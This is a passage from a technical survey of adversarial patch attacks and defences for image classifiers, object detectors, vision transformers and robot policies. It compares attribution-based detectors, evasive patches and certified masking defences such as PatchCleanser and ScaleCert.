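Adversarial pixel masking avoids attribution entirely. It puts a second network, MaskNet, in front of the object detector. For each pixel of the incoming image, MaskNet outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the detector receives the image multiplied by these numbers. MaskNet's weights ξ are the solution to

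min over ξ of E[ max over p of L( f(x′ ⊙ g(x′; ξ)), y ) ]

where x′ is the image with patch p, g is MaskNet, f is the object detector, y is the correct list of objects, and L measures the error. In each round of training, an attacker with full access to both networks first optimises a patch for a fixed number of steps. MaskNet then adjusts its weights to reduce the damage. It can do this by blocking the patch, but blocking ordinary objects would increase the error, so it should learn to let them through.

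On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, Chiang and colleagues put one 80 × 80 pixel patch at a random position. The attack lowered YOLOv3's score from 52.3 on clean images to 26.1 without a defence, but only from 52.0 to 46.8 with MaskNet, even though the attacker used 30 optimisation steps and MaskNet was trained against attacks that used only 10.

The results on INRIA look even better, but they may be inflated because Chiang and colleagues also retrained the object detector, which could have learned that a blanked square indicates a person. Each person had a patch in the middle of the body, and the score was 88.3 under the strongest attack and 92.2 with patches of random noise, compared with 87.8 on clean images. Chiang and colleagues argue that a blank area gives the detector nothing to use, but these scores suggest otherwise. When they kept the detector's weights fixed, the score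 was 83.0 on clean images and 82.0 under a 30-step attack.

MaskNet's performance also depends somewhat on the patches it trains with. On INRIA, its score fell from 88.6 with familiar patches to between 81.0 and 82.5 when the patches had a different position, size or shape. In some images, MaskNet covered people at the edge of the scene or missed parts of overlapping patches. Chiang and colleagues measure how well objects are detected after masking, but not how often MaskNet would correctly raise an alarm.

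### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. With tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 gives 196 tokens, and the network adds one more, the class token, from which it usually reads the label. In each layer, every token collects information from all the others. The attention weight of token i on token j is

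αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

where sᵢⱼ measures how well what token i is looking for matches what token j offers. The weights of each token add up to 1.

The exponential lets a single tile take most of the attention weight. If all 197 match scores are 0, every token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If a patch raises the score of its own tile to 8 while the others stay at 0, that tile gets exp(8) / (exp(8) + 196), or about 94%. This can't happen in the early layers of a convolutional network, where a patch can affect only nearby positions.

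*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes this weakness and uses it for attacks that draw the attention of all tokens to one tile. Patches covering 0.5% of the image, or about one tile, reduced the ImageNet accuracy of some vision transformers to as low as 0%. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) also finds that attention shifts to the attacked tile. In its tests, a patch still worked when moved to another tile, but failed when it was one pixel off the grid.

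The same paper proposes smoothing the attention by dividing the match scores by a number called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the score of 8 in the example becomes 4, and the tile's weight falls from 94% to about 22%. Smoothing made the networks more robust and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean images, which supports the view that concentrated attention helps cause the wrong label.

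A defender could measure the concentration directly by adding up the attention that a tile receives from all tokens in a layer, as the attack paper *Patch-Fool* (2022) does. *Patch-Fool* uses the fifth layer by default, because in later layers each token has mixed in so much information from other parts of the image that it no longer represents one place. The choice of layer would matter for a detector for the same reason.

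Attention weights still don't measure how much each tile contributes to the output. A token receives a weighted sum of values from the other tokens, so a tile's effect depends on both its weight and its content. If one tile has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 points for "toaster", and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 50, the second supplies all 5 points. High attention also occurs in clean images. *PatchGuard*, a 2025 paper on anomaly detection unrelated to the earlier defence of the same name, argues that very sparse attention makes a transformer easier to attack. In its tests on brain scans, images with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable. Concentrated attention may therefore be normal in the images that are easiest to attack, which would make an attention alarm least useful for those images.

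Not every attack on attention produces a bright tile. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that the usual patch attacks don't carry over directly to object detectors with deformable attention, where each token attends to only a few selected locations. It also presents an attack that disrupts attention without a patch, by adding faint noise to the whole image.

Defences for vision transformers are often motivated by shifts in attention but measure something else. *Protego* (2025) observes that attention regions differ in attacked images, but trains its detector on the token used for the prediction. It reports AUC scores above 0.95 for six common attacks, but this is not specific evidence about patches. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe patches as hijacking attention, but their defence acts before the first attention layer. It compares each token's values with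 the average for the same position in clean images, then alters the tokens that differ most. They found that altering the tokens covering half of the patch was enough, and report accuracy within 2 to 3% of clean-image accuracy, including for LaVAN patches.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains patch detectors on the features that a network computes for the whole image. With features from VGG16, a convolutional network, the detectors found familiar patches almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. With features from a vision transformer, performance dropped less on new patches. So transformers may contain a useful signal about patches, but this test doesn't show that the signal comes from attention.

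### Robot-control models

The most direct tests of attention as a way to find patches come from robot policies, most of which are built on transformers that process images and text together. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) measures how much a patch increases the attention to its location from words that matter for the robot's action, compared with the same scene without the patch. The paper uses this measure to make attacks stronger. A defender has no clean copy of the scene, so they can't compute the increase.

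*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses attention without a clean copy. The defence identifies regions that hold the policy's attention steadily over time. The robot's gripper also does this, so the defence lowers the attention score wherever the joint sensors and the camera's position indicate that the arm should be. It then tries up to nine edits on each remaining region, such as blurring it or filling it in from the surroundings. An edit qualifies if it reduces attention to the region and if a different type of edit leaves a similar pattern of attention elsewhere. Among these, the defence ranks edits higher if they reduce attention most and make the policy more certain of its next action.

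Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA, an open robot policy, in 40 simulated tasks. Without a patch or a defence, the robot succeeded in 68.75% of runs. A patch reduced this to 0%, and the defence raised it to 52.92%. The table shows what happened when they removed parts of the defence. Overlap is the area shared by the edited region and the patch, divided by their combined area.

| Version | Successful runs | Overlap |
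|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 52.92% | 50.83% |
| No correction for the robot's arm | 50.42% | 46.27% |
| Grey out all high-attention regions without testing edits | 7.08% | 14.94% |

The last row shows that high attention alone was a poor guide to the patch, even after the correction for the arm. Nearly all of the benefit depended on testing what an edit did. The correction made little difference to the success rate (six runs out of 240).

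The defence also reduced the robot's success when there was no attack. With a plain grey square in place of the patch, success fell from 67.92% to 59.17%, and the edited regions hardly overlapped the square. So the defence was editing other parts of the scene that the robot needed, rather than reacting to the presence of a square. On the longest tasks, success without any patch fell from 50% to 30%.

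Its benefit also varied with the policy. On another policy, NORA, success under attack rose only from 37.08% to 40.12%. Zhu and colleagues used patches made in advance, so they didn't test patches optimised to keep the policy's attention low or to resist the edits.

An alarm for a robot policy may not need attention. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) average the internal state of the policy π0.5 over all its tokens and apply a linear probe, a weighted sum with a cut-off. The averaging discards all information about where the patch is. When the patch appeared three times in a run, the probe still detected 82% of the moments with a patch and raised false alarms at 0.39% of the other moments. If 1 moment in 1,000 had a patch, about 17% of its alarms would be real, a higher share than for any of the attribution-based detectors. But Horiba and colleagues made only one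 patch per policy and leave unseen attacks to future work.

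## Can an attacker make a patch that attribution does not reveal?

An attacker can make a patch that attribution does not reveal, at least when the attribution method is Grad-CAM. Subramanya and colleagues found that Grad-CAM usually puts most of its attribution on an ordinary patch, but they also optimised patches to stay off the heat map by adding a penalty to the usual objective for any attribution inside the patch. On VGG19-BN, this lowered the energy ratio of targeted patches from 76.26% to 6.80%. The patch covers 8.2% of the image, so it got less attribution than it would have on an even map.

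In the table, success means that the network gives the target label or, for the untargeted attack, that the image loses its original label.

| Network and attack | Success, ordinary patch | Success, hidden patch | Energy ratio, ordinary | Energy ratio, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN, targeted | 99.98% | 77.88% | 76.26% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34, targeted | 100.0% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.3% | 5.3% |
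| GAIN, targeted | 94.34% | 94.70% | 37.90% | 3.2% |
| VGG19-BN, untargeted | 99.94% | 99.95% | 50.87% | 2.61% |

On the three standard networks, hiding the patch makes the attack less reliable, but only at producing the attacker's chosen label. On VGG19-BN, the hidden patches missed their target on about 22% of the images, but only 2.95% of the images kept their original label. The other 19% or so got a different wrong label. Failed attacks can't explain the low energy ratio, because even if every one of them had a ratio of zero, the successful attacks would average only 8.7%.

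The most discouraging result for a defender is for GAIN, the network trained with object outlines, where the hidden patches succeeded as often as the ordinary ones. Training a network to produce good heat maps on clean photographs apparently does little to keep its heat maps accurate under attack.

An attacker can also prepare a hidden patch in advance. Subramanya and colleagues made hidden versions of their 20 universal patches and tested them on GAIN with photographs they had not used in training. The energy ratios were all between 0.0% and 3.7%. The hidden patches produced their target labels on about 94% of the images on average, compared with 99% for ordinary universal patches, although the hidden "cow" patch succeeded on only 34.3%. The attacker had access to the network's internals in all these tests, and Subramanya and colleagues don't report whether a patch stays hidden on a different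 network.

The patches were less well hidden from occlusion maps. On GAIN, the energy ratio with occlusion fell from 80.44% to 31.59%, which is still almost four times the patch's share of the image area. Subramanya and colleagues optimised the patches only against Grad-CAM, so an attacker who also optimised against occlusion might get a lower ratio.

A very dark area on the heat map could look suspicious, especially where a person would expect some attribution. Subramanya and colleagues therefore made another version that encourages attribution in the opposite corner. The patch's corner then held 14.99% of the attribution and the opposite corner 7.57%, compared with 76.96% and 1.65% for an ordinary patch. The attack still produced the target class on 83.5% of the images. An even map would be a particular problem for SentiNet because it would cut out most of the picture, a region too large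 for its transplant test.

### How a map can miss the cause

Subramanya and colleagues don't analyse how their patches change the label without appearing on the map, but a small example shows one way it could happen. Suppose the photograph outside the patch gives 10 points to "bulldog" and 2 to "soccer ball". The patch takes 9 points away from "bulldog" and adds nothing to "soccer ball", which now wins by 2 to 1. A heat map for "soccer ball" is blank at the patch, because all the evidence for that label comes from the photograph. (A real patch would also have to keep every other label below 2.)

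In this example, the defender could explain the lead of "soccer ball" over "bulldog" instead of the score for "soccer ball" alone. The patch would then get 9 points and the photograph −8. But the defender would have to guess which label the patch has suppressed, and an attacker who expected this could try to hide the patch from that map too.

Integrated Gradients can also miss a patch, even though its scores always add up to the total change in output. Let p be 1 if the patch is present, let b be 1 if the background is present, and let the score for the wrong label be

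F = 12pb − 6p

With both the patch and the background present, the score is 6. Removing the patch lowers it to 0, so the patch is responsible for the whole score. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient with respect to p is 12α − 6, which averages 0, and the gradient with respect to b is 12α, which averages 6, so the background gets all 6 points of attribution. The patch gets none because it lowers the score while the background is faint and raises it once the background is strong, and these effects cancel. Occlusion would find the patch, since covering it lowers the score by 6.

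The example shows only that completeness doesn't rule out a hidden patch. Finding out how easily an attacker could produce this behaviour in a real network requires experiments.

### Covering the patch still works

A hidden patch can mislead a defender about where to look, but it can't affect what happens once the defender has covered it. If the defender replaces the patch area with fixed values c, such as plain grey, the result is

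(1 − m) ⊙ x′ + m ⊙ c = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ c

The formula no longer contains the patch's values d. In the four-pixel example from the beginning, covering the last pixel with 0.5 gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, whatever the attacker put there. The network therefore receives the clean photograph with a grey square on it, and its output is the same for a hidden patch as for an ordinary one.

Whether it then gives the right label depends on what the square covers. A square over an empty corner should rarely cause an error, but one over a dog's face might. The defender also has to cover the whole patch, because the attacker can optimise any pixels left visible to influence the label.

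Occlusion probably works better than these results suggest, because Subramanya and colleagues slid only a small black box across the image. They describe the original version of the method as using an 11 × 11 pixel box, which covers only 3% of a 64 × 64 patch, so the score might hardly fall. A box that covered the whole patch would remove its entire effect. Searching with large covers takes more computation than following a heat map, but the attacker can't control which regions are covered.

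### Does the masking test survive?

With 0.4% of the pixels masked, the masking test blacks out at most 14% of a LaVAN patch, and it relies on Integrated Gradients to choose the right pixels. An attacker could defeat the test by making Integrated Gradients rank other pixels higher.

If the mask covered only the surrounding photograph and changed the label only as often as it does on clean images, the test would flag 33% of the attacked images. That equals its false alarm rate, so an alarm would not help tell attacked images from clean ones. The real rate could be higher. The penalty for attribution makes the attack harder, so some hidden patches may win by only a small margin, and the label may then change wherever the mask falls.

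The attacker could also keep the ranking the same and strengthen the patch's effect. Suppose masking reduces the target label's lead by 5 points. If the lead is 4 points, the label changes, but if the attacker continues the optimisation until the lead is 12, the target label still leads by 7 after masking. This would defeat the masking test even with a perfect heat map, though covering the whole patch would still work.

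Subramanya and colleagues did not run the masking test on their hidden patches, and Jha, Jha and colleagues ran it only on ordinary ones. The two studies also used different attribution methods. A patch that avoids Grad-CAM may still show up with Integrated Gradients, just as the hidden patches partly showed up with occlusion. The next experiment is to optimise patches directly against the Integrated Gradients ranking and report how many survive the masking test.

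To evade the masking test, an attacker must fool the network and the attribution at once, as Jha, Jha and colleagues argue, but their argument doesn't show that this is difficult. In 2019, a referee of the confidence paper by Jha, Raj and colleagues wrote that an attacker who takes the attribution map into account could get high confidence scores for adversarial images, and pointed to published methods for doing it. The referee didn't run an experiment and was commenting on the confidence metric, but the objection also applies to the masking test because both defences choose pixels with Integrated Gradients.

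Subramanya and colleagues' results support the referee, at least by analogy. For Grad-CAM, the second requirement lowered the attacker's success rate by between 0 and 22 percentage points. That hinders attackers on some networks, but a defender shouldn't rely on it to prevent attacks.

### Tests against complete defences

An attacker who hides a patch from a heat map must still defeat the rest of the defence, which may filter, blur or repair the image. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested two complete defences: Hayes's early defence, which relies on a saliency map, and the smoothing method from *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018). (This is a different group from the one that developed adversarial pixel masking.)

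They first attacked each network as if it had no defence, and mostly reproduced the published results. Then they optimised the attack to account for the defence. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that the defended network still labelled correctly, for three patch sizes in pixels.

| Defence | Attack allows for it? | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
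| Hayes | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Gradient smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |

The smallest patch covered about 2% of the image and the attacker could place it only in a corner, but both defences still lost most of their benefit. Chiang and colleagues don't say whether the patches defeated Hayes's method by avoiding the saliency map or by remaining effective after partial masking, so the test doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the map.

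The defences had looked strong partly because they contain steps, such as thresholds, that give an attacker no useful gradient. An attack that ignores these steps optimises the patch for the wrong system. According to Chiang and colleagues, the developers of gradient smoothing had reported that it withstood a standard workaround for the missing gradient. Chiang and colleagues defeated it more directly, because the smoothing step alone supplied enough gradient. A defence's survival of one adaptive attack is therefore only weak evidence that it will survive another.

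In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences that have no proven guarantee. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They conclude that these attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, although the damage varied. SAC, which trains a network to outline patches, was easy to bypass, and so was gradient smoothing once the attacker made the patches smoother. PAD, which uses a large segmentation model to look for regions that don't belong in the scene, was hardly affected.

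Zheng and colleagues say that PAD and DIFFender held up because gradients are difficult to optimise. They attribute this to PAD's large model and to randomness in DIFFender, which repairs images with a diffusion model. They argue that Zmask and Jedi held up because a patch without the properties these defences look for is a weaker attack. Zmask looks for excessive activations inside the network, and Jedi looks for irregular pixel values.

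The argument for Zmask and Jedi is more reassuring, if it is right. A difficult gradient may only mean that nobody has yet found a good way to approximate it, as with gradient smoothing, while an attacker would find it much harder to give up a property that the patch needs in order to work. Zmask's result also fits the earlier evidence that patches depend on large activations. The evidence for Jedi is mixed. In *SpaNN*'s adaptive test, patches optimised to evade SpaNN reduced Jedi's detection rate well below what Jedi's developers had reported for attackers who knew about Jedi.

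Mehrotra and colleagues left adaptive attacks on concept-based masking to future work. They also note that, regardless of what the attacker knows, the concepts may not represent the network's reasoning perfectly, so the defence could mask pixels that are next to the patch but not exactly aligned with it.

### Patches that blend in

Some attackers want a patch to look natural to people, like a picture of a dog or a cartoon print on a shirt. This limits which patterns they can use but doesn't directly limit how strongly the network responds to them. The patch still has to change the label from a small area, so there is no obvious reason for its attribution to be spread out.

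Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, show that natural-looking patches are harder to find with an ordinary object detector trained to recognise patches. Its average precision was 72 out of 100 on five types of conspicuous patch and 53 on three natural-looking types. Their improved detector, NAPGuard, scored about 90 on the conspicuous types and 91 on the natural-looking ones. The paper's heat maps explain the patch detector's decisions, not those of the network under attack, so the experiment can't show whether natural-looking patches concentrate attribution less than conspicuous ones.

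Wu and colleagues think that natural-looking patches are hard to find because their fine detail, or high-frequency content, resembles the surroundings. But Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between natural-looking patches and others. They suggest instead that natural-looking patches differ more from the patches on which developers train their defences. In support of this, the average precision for people with one type of natural-looking patch rose from 71.37 to 85.71 after they retrained NAPGuard on a more varied collection.

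Their results also show that natural-looking patches are weaker attacks. The table gives the average precision for detecting people who wear a patch, so higher numbers are better for the defender. NutNet is the defence that greys out areas an image model can't reproduce well.

| Patch type | Natural-looking? | No defence | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | No | 33.89 | 74.36 | 72.32 |
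| T-SEA | No | 36.57 | 79.21 | 68.03 |
| TC-EGA | No | 44.41 | 68.20 | 80.16 |
| DM-NAP | Yes | 71.23 | 74.01 | 81.32 |
| GNAP | Yes | 73.48 | 81.26 | 80.50 |

Zheng and colleagues point out that most defences barely improve the results for natural-looking patches. But these patches also reduce detection much less, so there is less to recover. With NutNet, people wearing natural-looking patches were easier to detect than people wearing any of the conspicuous ones.

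Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, come closer to measuring attribution. They made patches that blend into the photograph so well that people in a small study picked out the attacked image only 4.2% of the time. The patches cover 14% of the image and made four networks label more than 99% of ImageNet photographs "toaster". On average, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in 70% of cases, ranging from 53.70% for ResNet-50 to 81.30% for the larger of two vision transformers.

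This is less impressive than it sounds, because a point chosen at random would miss a patch of that size 86% of the time. The peak still fell on the patch about twice as often as chance would predict. Chance is an imperfect comparison, though, because the attack chooses the patch's position partly by what the network already relies on. Dutta and Zhang don't report how often the peak falls in the same area on the clean photograph, or what share of the attribution the patch holds. Their results suggest that blending in can move the peak of the map, but don't show how much it reduces concentration.

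They also tested the patches against six defences on ResNet-50, including two that rely on saliency maps. The table gives the share of attacked images that still got the target label after the defence.

| Patch | Hayes | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' type | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| LaVAN | 54.0% | 0.3% |
| Nearly invisible patch | 89.8% | 99.8% |

Dutta and Zhang made the patches against the undefended network, so these defences failed against patches that were not optimised to evade them. The saliency map may not be the only reason they failed. A patch that blends into one photograph might not work on others, and would then pass Jujutsu's transplant test even if the box was in the right place.

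A patch needs space to blend in reliably. On the larger vision transformer, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of images when the patch covered 14% of the area, at least 90.7% when it covered 4% or more, and 72.2% when it covered 2%. A LaVAN-sized patch can therefore still be dangerous, but the attack fails on over a quarter of images when a patch that small must also be hidden.

### What would count as a convincing test?

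A test should start by reproducing the detector's published results with an ordinary attack, as Chiang and colleagues did. If an attack designed to evade the detector then succeeds, readers know that it did so because of the attacker's knowledge and not because the defence was copied incorrectly. The attack should target the whole system, including attribution, thresholds, masking and any repair. If it fails, the researchers should try other ways around the steps that block gradients and check whether a longer optimisation changes the result.

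The most important measure is the share of images on which the patch both changes the label and goes undetected. An attack needs both, because the defence has worked if it detects the patch, and an undetected patch does little harm unless it changes the label. Researchers should measure this share using a detection threshold that they set in advance on clean photographs, and report the false alarm rate at that threshold.

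Independent tests should also measure how much a defence damages clean images. Hayes reports that his defence makes a network misclassify 12% of clean images, whereas *Local Gradients Smoothing* reports a fall in clean accuracy of 22.8% for the same method. The latter paper attributes the fall to the defence damaging the evidence for the correct label, because the saliency map of a clean photograph highlights the real object. The result can depend heavily on the network and settings, which is a reason to test a detector on the system that will use it.

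A defence's accuracy at locating patches is a poor substitute for these measurements. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet was the best at preventing successful attacks, even though its accuracy at locating patches was only average. A defence may need to cover only the part of a patch that the attack depends on, and one that covers the patch perfectly may also remove the person. PAD did well on digital images but did worse than many other defences on photographs of printed patches, because it often misidentified people as patches. It also took about 30 seconds per image.

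Tests of an attribution-based detector should include patches optimised to avoid the detector's own heat map, not just patches hidden from Grad-CAM. They should also cover natural-looking patches, patches made for a single image and patches that still work when partly masked, in a range of sizes and positions. A useful control is to mask the known location of each patch completely. If this restores the correct label but the detector doesn't raise an alarm, the detector has failed to find the patch or has masked too little of it. If the label is still wrong, the patch is probably hiding part of the object, and a better heat map wouldn't help.

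Even a test that includes all of this covers only attacks that somebody has thought of. After breaking both defences they examined, Chiang and colleagues turned to defences with proven guarantees, which hold however good the attacker's optimiser is.

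## Can masking give a guarantee without attribution?

Masking can give a guarantee if the defender covers every part of the image in turn instead of using a heat map to choose where to mask. The simplest detector of this kind classifies the unmasked image, then classifies it again under each mask, and raises an alarm if any mask changes the label. If one of the masks is certain to cover the patch, hiding the patch from a heat map doesn't help the attacker.

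### Why the alarm must sound

The defender first chooses a set of masks such that any patch up to a stated size lies completely under at least one of them. Let x be the clean image, x′ the patched image and y the true label, and write x_M for image x under mask M. The proof needs one condition, which is that the network gives x_M the label y for every mask M in the set. It then takes four steps:

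1. The attacker puts a patch somewhere on x, and the network gives the patched image x′ a wrong label.
2. Some mask M covers the whole patch. The two images are identical outside the patch, so x′_M = x_M.
3. The network gives x_M the label y, so it also gives x′_M the label y.
4. The label of x′ is wrong and the label of x′_M is right, so the two differ and the detector raises an alarm.

For example, nine 3 × 3 masks are enough to cover any 2 × 2 patch in an image of 6 × 6 pixels. Each mask spans columns 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6, and rows 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6. Any two neighbouring columns or rows fit inside one of these ranges, so every patch fits under at least one mask. The overlap is necessary, because with only columns 1–3 and 4–6, a patch on columns 3 and 4 would not fit under any mask.

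Suppose the network labels the clean picture "banana" under all nine masks. An attacker puts a patch on columns 3–4 and rows 5–6, and the label changes to "toaster". The mask over columns 3–5 and rows 4–6 hides the patch, so the label under that mask is still "banana", and the alarm sounds.

A patch p pixels wide can start at n − p + 1 positions along each side of an image n pixels wide. A mask of width p + s − 1 covers s neighbouring starting positions along each side, so the defender needs ⌈(n − p + 1)/s⌉² masks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 224 × 224 image and a 32 × 32 patch (2% of the area), the defender needs 6 × 6 = 36 masks if each is 64 pixels wide. Only 9 are needed at 96 pixels wide, but each then hides 18% of the image instead of 8%, so the network is more likely to misclassify the image.

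The proof's condition applies to clean images with known labels, so developers check it in advance on a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate. An image that fails the condition is still safe from any patch that fits under a mask that keeps the true label, but this partial protection helps little if the attacker can choose the patch's position. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked such images with 2% patches. For almost all of the ImageNet images, they could change the label without raising an alarm.

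### Minority Reports and the cost of small steps

*ScaleCert*, by Han, Xu and colleagues, credits the first certified detection of patches to Minority Reports, a defence that Michael McCoyd and colleagues published in 2020. The defence slides a mask across the image in small steps and arranges the resulting labels in a grid. The mask is slightly larger than the patch, so several neighbouring positions cover the patch completely, and their labels form a block that differs from the rest. If the mask is two pixels wider than the patch and moves one pixel at a time, the block is at least 3 × 3. A detector that looks for whole blocks can ignore a single odd label, which may have nothing to do with an attack.

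Moving the mask in small steps requires many runs of the network. Han and colleagues estimate that Minority Reports needs about 36,481 runs (191 mask positions in each direction) to check one 224 × 224 image for patches covering 2% of it, which took about 49 seconds on a V100 graphics card. The set of 36 larger masks gives the same kind of guarantee with about a thousandth of the runs.

### Limiting what a patch can reach

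The 2020 defence PatchGuard applies masks inside networks with small receptive fields, where each grid position depends on only a small square of the image. If these squares are r pixels wide and start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide affects at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ positions in each direction. With r = 17, s = 8 and p = 32, the limit is 6, so the patch can corrupt at most 36 of the 676 positions in a 26 × 26 grid.

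A 6 × 6 window on the grid can therefore hide every position the patch affects. Trying the window in different places takes little computation, because the network runs only once and the defender adds up the evidence again without the hidden positions. PatchGuard masks the window with suspiciously strong evidence for a label. The mask removes strong evidence that an attacker concentrates in one window, and weak evidence can't outweigh the rest of the image. For some images, the defender can prove that the right label wins whether the patch's evidence is strong or weak.

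Accuracy suffers because a network that sees only small squares can't easily recognise a large object by its overall shape. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchGuard labels 54.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and certifies 26.0% against patches covering 2% of the image. Han and colleagues list a certified rate of 33.9% for PatchGuard++, its successor for detection.

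### ScaleCert: a guarantee from a few neurons

ScaleCert (Han et al., NeurIPS 2021) comes closest to combining a proof with the idea that a patch works through a few features. Han and colleagues first took the 200 positions with the strongest activations in an early layer for each image and grouped neighbouring ones. These positions formed a single cluster in about 75% of patched images and three or more clusters in most clean images.

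The defence sums the activations across all channels at each position, keeps the top 10% to 20% of positions, and sets the rest to zero. Han and colleagues call the remaining neurons "superficial important neurons" because they are in a shallow layer. They fine-tune the network to work with only these neurons. The detector then traces which pixels feed into them and moves a mask over only those parts of the image. It raises an alarm if a block of neighbouring masks changes the label.

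Skipping the other masks doesn't weaken the proof. The network has already discarded everything they would hide, so the result of each skipped mask is known without running the network. For this to hold, the detector also has to keep the masked area out of the top group, which it does by giving that area the lowest value on the map.

ScaleCert certified 60.4% of ImageNet photographs against patches covering 1% of the pixels, compared with 36.3% for PatchGuard++, the best earlier result. It certified 55.4% against 2% patches and 52.8% against 3% patches. The improvement may have come mainly from using an ordinary network instead of one with small receptive fields, and pruning to sparse neurons may mainly have saved computation. Zhou and colleagues list a similar result, 56.3% against 2% patches, for an adapted version of Minority Reports, which masks the image and doesn't prune neurons.

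Zhou and colleagues also call ScaleCert's guarantee weaker than a deterministic one because, they say, its strategy can be broken. The published proof may have a gap, since it doesn't cover a step that merges overlapping masks into larger ones to save time. If the merged masks depend on which neurons survive, a patch could make the detector use masks that nobody checked on the clean image. With merging, the detector needed 25 to 64 masks and took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per image.

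Han and colleagues also optimised patches to keep the early activations low. As they increased the penalty for strong activations, the patch detection rate fell from 99.8% to 82.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 85.6% to 7.9%. This test supports the idea that patches need strong early activations, although it covers only one kind of adaptive attack.

### A second round of masks recovers the label

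When two masked versions of an image have different labels, the detector knows that something is wrong but not which label is right. PatchCleanser answers this with a second round of masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, set out its procedure:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
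2. Otherwise, find the majority label and take each mask that disagrees with it. Keep this mask in place and add every other mask in turn.
3. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, return it.
4. If no disagreeing mask passes this test, return the majority label.

A clean image gets a certificate if the network gives it the true label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself.

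To see why this is enough, suppose a patch on such an image changes the network's label from "banana" to "toaster". The mask that covers the patch gives "banana", so if all masks agree, they agree on "banana". If the majority label is wrong, the covering mask disagrees with it. Adding any second mask to the covering mask still gives "banana", because the image is clean apart from the two masks, so the procedure returns "banana". If the majority label is "banana", a mask that gives a different label cannot overturn it, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label back to "banana".

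The condition is strict, since one wrong label among 666 loses the certificate. Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% of the pictures for a small network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. For the small network, a single mask near the border led to an error rate of about 3%, but the four masks over the centre led to error rates of 50% to 59%. The central masks hide the digits on speed limit signs, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

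Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, which raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. The improvement over the published PatchCleanser results is probably smaller, because its networks were also trained on partly covered images. The training doesn't affect the guarantee, which holds for any network that passes the check.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

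For certified detection, the comparison by Zhou and colleagues shows a trade-off between certificates and false alarms. The table gives their ImageNet results for patches covering 2% of the image and 36 masks. Every result uses the same transformer, which labels 82.5% of clean images correctly. The last column counts correctly labelled images that have a certificate and don't themselves set off the alarm.

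| Alarm rule | Certified accuracy | Clean images flagged | Certified and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only confident disagreement (PatchGuard++ rule) | 61.4% | 8.0% | 61.4% |
| Any disagreement | 69.3% | 24.1% | 69.3% |
| Disagreement or low confidence (HiCert) | 82.0% | 56.6% | 42.4% |

Zhou and colleagues' method, HiCert, also raises an alarm when a masked version gets the same label as the unmasked image but the network's confidence is below a threshold, here 80%. This extends the proof to images on which some masks lead to a wrong label, provided that the network's confidence is below the threshold each time. If the patch lies under such a mask, the network gives the masked version the same low-confidence label as before the attack. The alarm then goes off whether or not that label matches the one for the unmasked attacked image.

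HiCert has the highest certified accuracy at an 80% threshold, 82.0%, but nearly half of the images it certifies set off the alarm even without a patch. A detector that flagged every image would certify all of them. The last column matters more to a user who wants unattacked images to pass, and the plain rule does better there. The best published figure for the plain rule in the comparison is still 74.6%, from ViP, a 2022 defence with a stronger transformer.

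The next table gives recovery results on ImageNet against 2% patches. The first three rows come from Lyu and colleagues, and the last two come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with improved training (2023) | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE (2024) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
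| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, and its figure rises to 63.5% for patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the area. MRCert certifies fewer images but addresses a different problem, which is that when PatchCleanser returns the right label for an attacked image, the user cannot confirm that the label is guaranteed. The obvious check is whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image. A successfully attacked image always fails this check, because its unmasked label is wrong and masking the patch restores the right one.

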